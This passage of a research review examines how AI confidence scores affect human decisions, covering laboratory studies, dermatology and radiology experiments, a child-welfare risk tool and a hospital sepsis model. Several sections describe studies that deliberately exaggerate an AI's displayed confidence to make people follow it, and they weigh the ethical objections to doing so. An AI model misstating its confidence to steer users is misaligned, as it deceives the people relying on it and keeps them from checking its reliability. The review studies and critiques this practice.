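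Real miscalibration may also be harder to detect than miscalibration in the laboratory. Half the answers in the dots experiment were wrong, so participants saw about 25 errors. A system that reports 98% confidence but is right 95% of the time would average five errors in 100 cases, when its scores imply two. By chance, it would make three or fewer errors in about a quarter of such sets of 100 cases. A user who learned every outcome could easily miss the problem, and one who learned only some outcomes, months later, would be even less likely to notice it.

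The dots experiment may underestimate people because participants had no independent knowledge of the answer. In many real tasks, people can check some answers themselves, which gives them feedback.

### Exaggerated confidence that improved decisions

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) reported the main result in favour of miscalibrated scores in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants dated paintings, recognised cities, detected sarcasm and predicted incomes by moving a pointer between two possible answers, placing it closer to an answer the more confident they were. They then saw the AI's position and could move their own. The "AI" was actually the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074.

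The researchers first collected answers from 246 people and found that they changed their response only about half the time after seeing the advice. From these data they built a model of how people react, then searched for the change in confidence that would make people's final answers best according to that model. For an answer with logit A, the AI showed

1 / (1 + exp(−(αA + β))).

The number α stretches the scores and β raises the lowest confidence the AI can show, but neither changes the AI's answers. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, a confidence of 0.60 becomes 0.80 and one of 0.90 becomes 0.96.

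They then randomly gave new participants either the original or the exaggerated scores, with 50 people per task. Exaggeration raised accuracy on nearly all of the four tasks. When they repeated two of the tasks in the UK, exaggeration raised accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The improvement was statistically significant in the combined US and UK data (p = 0.009).

The AI was better than people on every task, and the gains were larger on the two tasks where it was most accurate.

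| Task | People alone | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 90.1% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% |
| Income | 70.1% | 78.1% |

Under these conditions, almost anything that makes people follow the AI more often will improve their accuracy. A smaller experiment with paintings supports this explanation. Two of its groups saw the same confidence score for every answer, so they could not use the scores to decide which answers to trust.

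| Confidence shown | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Exaggerated | 69.9% | 82.7% |
| Always high | 70.3% | 81.5% |
| Always at a lower level | 63.2% | 79.8% |

After adjusting for people's first answers, the average gain was 19.0 points with the original scores, 28.5 with the exaggerated ones and 29.1 with constant high confidence. The groups had only 23 to 28 people each, so small differences mean little, but constant high confidence apparently worked as well as exaggerated scores that still varied. The benefit therefore probably came from persuading people to follow a better adviser rather than from helping them see which advice was good.

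The title of Stanford HAI's news article about the study, *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance*, is misleading because the AI's answers were equally accurate in both groups.

### Adjusting for how people weigh probabilities

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* describes a different reason to change calibrated scores. In prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. The paper uses the weighting function

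w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

with γ = 0.71, a value estimated from an earlier survey of Americans. By this formula, people treat a stated 90% like 79% and a stated 10% like 17%. The correction reverses the function, so a calibrated score of 0.79 appears as a little over 0.9 and one of 0.17 as about 0.1. Like the transformation by Vodrahalli and colleagues, it makes confident scores look more confident.

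The researchers tested the correction with 150 people who saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity, and with 175 people who decided on loans. Different groups saw uncalibrated or calibrated scores, with or without the correction. Calibration alone reduced ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but made almost no difference to people's behaviour. Adding the correction to calibrated scores significantly increased the correlation between the model's predictions and people's actions. Reported trust was about the same with all of these scores.

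A higher correlation means that people followed the scores more closely, so the result shows that a more extreme display influences people more. It doesn't show whether they made better decisions, because the rain task had no right answer to compare with. Whether to cancel at a 40% chance of rain depends on how much a person minds getting wet.

### When distortion could help, and the objections to it

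Distorting the shown confidence can help when people give the AI's advice too little weight. Vodrahalli and colleagues analyse a simple case in which a person either keeps their own answer or adopts the AI's answer and confidence. Because the person overvalues their own judgement, they switch only if the AI's confidence is more than 0.10 higher than theirs.

Suppose a person is 0.75 confident and right 75% of the time. The AI is right 80% of the time, but the person ignores it when it shows a confidence of 0.80. If it shows 0.86 instead, the person switches, and their accuracy rises by 5 percentage points. The log loss of the final response also improves, from 0.56 to 0.51. But if the AI is right only 76% of the time, the same display increases the log loss to 0.59, because the person is right slightly more often but much too confident. Distorting the shown confidence therefore works best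 when the AI is clearly more accurate than the person, and the smallest change that makes the person switch is usually best.

The designer has to know the user well to get this right. Two people might both be 0.75 confident, although one is right 70% of the time and the other 85%. Under the same switching rule, both switch to an AI answer that has an 80% chance of being right if its confidence is shown as 0.86. In such cases, switching raises the first person's accuracy by 10 points and lowers the second's by 5. Vodrahalli and colleagues applied one transformation to everyone, and they note that nobody can model an individual perfectly.

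An exaggerated score also misleads users when one mistake is much worse than another. A user who wants to accept only answers with at least a 90% chance of being right will accept some with an 80% chance if the display turns 0.80 into 0.92. Users with different thresholds can all use a calibrated score, whereas a distorted score has to be designed for a particular decision.

Adjusting the shown confidence also raises ethical concerns. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their AI can mislead the user and say that the method is not currently suitable for practical use. Li and colleagues ask whether developers should be allowed to adjust confidence even with good intentions, since the same technique could push people towards choices that harm them. A company that earns money when customers follow its recommendations would have a reason to exaggerate its AI's confidence. Fregosi and colleagues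 add that exaggeration makes people more likely to accept wrong answers, which is most dangerous when the stakes are high.

Supporters of distortion can reply that if people reliably treat 90% as 79%, showing the undistorted number also leaves them with a false belief. This is a reasonable argument for helping people understand probabilities, for example by telling them how often answers with a given score have been right. It is a weaker argument for secretly changing the number, because users can then no longer check the score against actual outcomes.

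### Matching the AI's confidence to the person's

Another approach keeps the scores calibrated and also adapts them to what the person already knows. According to the theory of human-alignment, people can then safely trust the AI more as its confidence rises. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested this idea in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, using a card game with 703 participants, 302 of whom provided data for adjusting the scores.

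In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red or black. They stated their confidence, saw the AI's probability of red, and could change their guess. The AI was calibrated by design. Each score it gave applied to two equally common piles, one with more red cards than the score implied and one with fewer.

The researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards people saw. For example, the AI might give a 45% chance of red for two piles, one 35% red and the other 55% red. In the low-alignment group, people tended to see too few red cards from the 55% pile, so they and the AI both leaned towards black when red was the better guess. A second group saw cards biased the other way, and a third saw an unbiased sample. A fourth group saw the same cards as the low-alignment group, but the researchers had recalibrated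 the AI's scores separately for each level of people's confidence (multicalibration).

| Group | Largest alignment error | ECE of the AI's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cards biased towards the AI's score | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| The same, after multicalibration | 0.12 | 0.033 |
| Cards biased away from the AI's score | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Unbiased cards | 0.06 | 0.055 |

When people's first guess was not the best one, their probability of ending up with the best guess was at least 0.15 higher in the two high-alignment groups than in the low-alignment group. Yet the low-alignment group had a lower measured ECE, so calibration error was a poor guide to how useful the scores were.

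Multicalibration helped much less, improving the rate of best guesses by about 0.02. The evidence for this improvement was strong when people's first guess was already the best one and weak otherwise. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger benefit from finer bins or more data but have not tested this.

The large difference between the other groups may not come from alignment alone. Shared errors are a likely part of the explanation, because changing the cards also changed how often people and the AI made the same mistakes. In the low-alignment group, the AI often agreed with people's wrong guesses and so gave them no reason to reconsider. The researchers calculated the best accuracy people could have achieved if their trust rose with both confidences, and it hardly differed between groups. In theory, poor alignment limits this best possible accuracy, so the limit cannot explain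 most of the difference in how people actually performed.

### Why the results differ

The experiments with overstated confidence differed in how good participants were at the task and in whether they received feedback, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other.

| Study | People alone | AI | Feedback during the main task | Result of overstated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
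| Li and colleagues | 65% | 70% | No | Smaller gain in accuracy |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues | 64–73% | 78–90% | No | Higher accuracy on most tasks |
| Dhuliawala and colleagues | Could not know the answer | 70% | Yes | Lower bets and worse judgements |
| Li and Steyvers | Could not know the answer | 50% | Yes | People learned to correct the scores |

The first two studies both used photographs of American cities and gave no feedback, but exaggerating the AI's confidence slightly increased the benefit of advice in the experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues and reduced it in the one by Li and colleagues. The most plausible reason is that the AI's advantage over people differed. In the first experiment the AI was 17 points more accurate than people, so they should have switched to its answer in most disagreements. In the second it was only 5 points more accurate, so people gained by being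 selective about when to switch. With well-calibrated scores, they were selective enough to beat the AI by about 7 points. Overconfident scores mainly made them accept more of the AI's wrong answers.

The two studies also differed in the number of possible answers, the way people responded and the size of the exaggeration, so this comparison is not proof. A direct test would use the same photographs and exaggeration with AIs of different accuracy.

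Dhuliawala and colleagues see no contradiction between their results and those of Vodrahalli and colleagues, who did not study how people adapt to exaggerated confidence over time. If users learn whether the AI was right, they will probably discount exaggerated scores, as people did within 50 trials of the dots experiment, and the persuasive effect will fade. They may also become more cautious after the first few confident errors. If users never learn the outcomes, exaggeration may keep working, but they then cannot discover when the AI has become less accurate and no longer deserves the extra trust.

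## Evidence from professionals and from systems in use

Most participants in the laboratory experiments were online workers doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments. Dermatologists and radiologists have years of practice and often know things about a patient that the AI does not. This experience and knowledge could help them use a confidence score well or lead them to ignore it.

### Skin-cancer diagnosis with class probabilities

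Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, asked 302 people from 41 countries to diagnose photographs of pigmented skin lesions, first alone and then with help from a neural network. Just over half were board-certified dermatologists, and most of the others were dermatology residents or general practitioners. The photographs were shown in sets of 28, with four from each of seven diagnostic classes.

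When participants saw the network's softmax probabilities for all seven classes, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. A single probability that the lesion was malignant did not improve accuracy, and neither did a display of similar images with known diagnoses. The malignancy probability might help a doctor decide whether to take a biopsy, but it cannot distinguish melanoma from the other two malignant classes.

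The network alone recognised 77.7% of the images in an average class, about the same as people with its help. When the researchers combined the diagnoses of simulated groups of participants with the network's probabilities, accuracy reached 81.0%, compared with 76.9% for the network and 73.7% for the groups. *Man, Machine, or Both*, a commentary on AI in dermatology, cites this study as evidence that people and AI together outperform either alone, which is true only of these pooled opinions.

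The least experienced participants changed 26.0% of their initial diagnoses after seeing the AI's output, and the experts changed 14.7%. Experts gained only when they had been unsure:

| Expert's initial diagnosis | Change in accuracy with help | Changed a diagnosis that conflicted with the network's |
|---|---|---|
| Not confident | +13.4 points | 53.9% |
| Confident | −0.7 points | 29.8% |

These figures are rough. The most experienced group had only 15 people, and the researchers inferred confidence from how quickly people answered, so an expert who was sure but slow would count as unconfident.

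Participants changed their diagnosis more often when the network gave its top class a much higher probability than it gave theirs. This suggests that they paid attention to the probabilities, not just the order of the classes. But nobody saw the network's answer without its probabilities, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from the answer alone.

*A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* reports a similar result with a newer network. Showing 41 clinicians the network's class probabilities raised their accuracy from 69% to 80%, and the network alone achieved 81%. Accuracy rose by 17% for the least competent group, 12% for the middle group and 6% for the most competent.

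### Wrong advice and rejected advice

In a second study, with 155 people, Tschandl and colleagues tested the effect of misleading AI output by rearranging the probabilities on some images so that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis received the highest one. The median change in accuracy was +9.5 points with the network's ordinary output and −6.3 points with the altered output. People at every level of experience were susceptible.

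The rearrangement moved the probabilities between diagnoses but kept their values, so wrong answers looked as confident as right ones normally do. Participants could not detect the errors from the scores and had to rely on the photograph. The researchers chose this test to represent an AI facing unfamiliar images or a deliberate attack. The test does not measure how often such errors occur in a clinic.

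Professionals can accept a model's errors even when they see its uncertainty score. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw images of blood cells with a model's prediction and its uncertainty. They agreed with the model in 12 of their 30 responses to wrong predictions. The test was tiny and had no comparison group without the score, so the score may still have prevented some mistakes.

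Other clinicians reject too much advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists failed to adopt the AI's right answer in 1,245 of the 1,384 cases where their own was wrong. They gave up their own right answer in only 82 of the 569 cases where the AI was wrong. Radiologists reading knee scans in Campagner and colleagues' data showed the same reluctance. A confidence score would help professionals like these mainly by making them more willing to accept good advice.

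### Radiologists who saw AI probabilities

In a larger experiment, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients. They gave a probability for each condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw probabilities from an AI that had only the X-ray, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results.

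Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the standard. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Its AUROC for separating patients with a condition from those without it was 0.85. An ideal combination of the AI's probabilities with a radiologist's would have reached 0.88.

The participants did not achieve this gain. Seeing the AI's probabilities reduced the average difference between their estimates and the AI's by 18.3%, but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Clinical history reduced their average error by 4.0%.

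The average combines two opposite effects. The AI's probabilities made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but less accurate when its probability was in the middle of the range. Ideally, a middling probability would lead radiologists to rely on their own judgement and would not reduce their accuracy. The AI also improved the accuracy of radiologists who were unsure, but reduced it for those who had been confident that a condition was absent.

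Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how radiologists combine the two sources:

log-odds of final belief = d × log-odds from own reading + b × log of the AI's likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the AI's output is among patients with the condition than among patients without it. In the estimates, d was close to 1 and b was smaller, so radiologists gave the AI too little weight. This mistake alone would not make their decisions worse, because someone who adjusts in the right direction but too little misses some useful changes and makes only changes that a perfect reasoner would also make.

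The harm comes instead from treating the AI's probability as independent evidence. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a probability of 0.40 for this patient. The AI detects the same shadow and also gives 0.40. If the AI has no information that the radiologist lacks, the radiologist should stay at 0.40.

A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent of their own counts the shadow twice. The AI's likelihood ratio is (0.40/0.60) / (0.20/0.80) = 2.67. Multiplying the radiologist's odds of 0.67 by this ratio gives odds of 1.78, or a probability of 0.64. Even with b = 0.5, the probability rises to 0.52. The radiologist may then order treatment for a patient who probably does not have the condition, although both original estimates were reasonable.

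The skilled quiz players studied by Gor and colleagues may have made a similar mistake. When one of their two AI teammates repeated the team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. Siding with two votes against one is often sensible, but not if the two share a misconception.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases are best given either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its output. If radiologists learned to combine their own judgment with the AI's output correctly, many more cases should go to radiologists with AI help.

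Because the researchers assigned the displays at random, the experiment is good evidence about how AI probabilities affected these radiologists. Their accuracy was also similar to that of the doctors who originally read the X-rays. But no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment also could not separate the effect of the AI's confidence from the effect of its advice, because the probability conveyed both, so a plain "present" or "absent" might have worked better or worse.

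In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 clinicians diagnosed breast ultrasound images, first alone, then with the AI's answer but no probabilities, and then with its probabilities for healthy, benign and malignant tissue. Later stages added the location of the suspected tumour. The abstract reports that high confidence increased trust and led clinicians to over-rely on the AI, while low confidence made them slower and less trusting. This is weak evidence about the effect of showing a score. Everyone completed the stages in the same order, so practice or tiredness could explain differences between stages, and images with high scores may differ from images with low scores in other ways.

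### Risk scores and confidence in an answer

Many systems in daily use score the risk of a future event rather than confidence in an answer. If a classifier labels a lesion "melanoma" with a confidence of 0.30, the label is probably wrong. A hospital model's score of 30% for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is an estimate of risk, not a prediction that the patient will get sepsis. If the score is calibrated, about 30 of every 100 patients who receive it will get sepsis, which can be reason enough for a doctor to act.

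Researchers can often check a diagnosis using field data, but they cannot conclude that a risk estimate of 30% was too high because one patient stayed well. Staff also respond to risk scores, and their response can change the outcome. If early antibiotics prevent sepsis in a high-risk patient, an accurate warning will look like a false alarm in the records.

### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

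In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-welfare hotline a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20. Workers use the score when deciding whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. The score is a rank, not a probability. A 20 means that the predicted probability of a later event, such as the child's removal from home, is in the highest 5%. If the score for removal is at least 18, the tool flags the case for mandatory investigation, and workers need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

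A technical fault sometimes made the tool calculate scores from wrong data, such as zeros in place of real records. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out what the scores should have been. Their data cover 11,802 cases from before and after the tool's introduction. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

| Cases after the tool's introduction | Share investigated |
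|---|---|
| All flagged cases | 66% |
| Cases flagged by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |

Workers therefore overrode 34% of all flags and 43% of the mistaken ones, but they still took the tool into account. After it was introduced, the share investigated among cases that deserved a flag under the correct calculation rose from 58% to 71%, while the share of all cases investigated stayed at about 45%.

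These results do not prove that workers recognised particular scores as wrong. Workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which still contained the correct information. If they had decided from those sources alone, they would also have investigated more of the cases whose correct score was higher. The data also cannot show how many needless investigations the mistaken flags caused, because nobody knows how many of the same cases workers would have investigated without the flags. The flags added 12 percentage points to the investigation rate if that share was 45%, and nothing if it was 57%.

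The comparison also treats the correctly calculated score as the truth, although it is only the same model's prediction from better data. Investigation outcomes give some independent support. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for services in more than half of those with underestimated scores and in 15% of the others. This measure depends on the social workers' judgement and is unavailable for families that nobody investigated.

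De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to the original records helped the workers, as did their experience of making these decisions before the tool existed. They ask whether people hired after the tool was introduced would do as well. Access to the records may also help explain why the workers coped better with errors than the dermatology participants, who had only the photograph to check the AI's advice against. But the errors in the two studies also differed in size and kind.

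### A sepsis model in hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. It comes from Epic Systems, an American medical software company, and hundreds of US hospitals have used it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found poor calibration and poor discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.63.

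A score of 6 or more triggered an alert in 6,971 of these stays. The alerts covered 843 of the 2,552 stays in which the patient developed sepsis and missed the other two-thirds. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. That was better than the roughly 7% expected from selecting patients at random, but a doctor could easily have learned to dismiss the alerts.

The result depends on how sepsis is defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes. A score can be calibrated for one definition and badly miscalibrated for another, so a hospital needs to know which definition the developer used.

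Epic released a second version in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own past patients. For each system, they chose the alert threshold that caught 60% of the patients with sepsis. The last column of the table is the share of individual scores at or above the threshold that were followed by sepsis during the same visit.

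| Health system | AUROC per visit | Alert threshold | High scores followed by sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 14% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 24% |

The new version discriminated better than the old one at every site, but its scores are not calibrated probabilities of sepsis during the visit. If they were, at least 37% of scores of 37 or more at Emory would have preceded sepsis, but only 14% did. The share of scores at or above the threshold that preceded sepsis was lower than the threshold in all four systems, although only narrowly at Michigan.

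Staff responses to the alerts complicate this comparison. If alerts led to treatment that prevented sepsis, the true risk was higher than the table suggests. But Wong and colleagues point out that alerts may also have prompted doctors to order antibiotics and laboratory cultures, which were part of the study's definition of sepsis. That would make the model look more accurate than it was.

The AUROC per visit also overstates how useful the score is at any one moment. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many researchers judge such models by each patient's highest score, but a nurse sees the current score and cannot know whether it will be the highest. When Wong and colleagues evaluated each score separately as a forecast of sepsis within four hours, the AUROC was 0.75 to 0.86. Staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts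 to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours.

This study measured the model in real use but did not test whether showing staff its scores helped patients. Every site was already using the old version for alerts before switching to the new one, so no group of staff worked without a score.

### How staff judge these systems

In interviews for *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences*, doctors who used an AI to sort chest X-rays said they became more confident in it when its output matched their own reading or a radiologist's report. One wanted to know its sensitivity and specificity (the shares of ill and healthy people, respectively, that it classifies correctly). Another felt reassured by a briefing on its high sensitivity.

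These judgements are about the system as a whole, whereas a confidence score is meant to distinguish between cases. Interviews cannot show how often doctors act on these views.

Trust and reliance can move in opposite directions. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, found only one study that measured trust directly, an experiment on sore throats. Clinicians gave the familiar Centor score, a simple checklist, an average trust rating of 4.95, compared with 4.65 and 4.62 for two AI displays. Higher agreement with the AI coincided with lower trust. The AI's advice was always right, so the experiment could not test whether clinicians would reject bad advice. The review rated the evidence for better diagnosis as low-certainty.

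Some randomised trials have found that AI assistance as a whole helps. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics*, another review, describes one such trial, in which non-expert physicians diagnosed 53.9% of cases correctly with AI and 43.8% without it. The review also found that researchers reported effects on workflow, confidence and user experience much more often than effects on patients' health.

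None of the studies in this section randomly assigned staff to see the same AI answers for current patients with or without a calibrated confidence score, so they do not show whether the score itself improves professional decisions. A trial to settle this would need to follow patients long enough to find out who was right.
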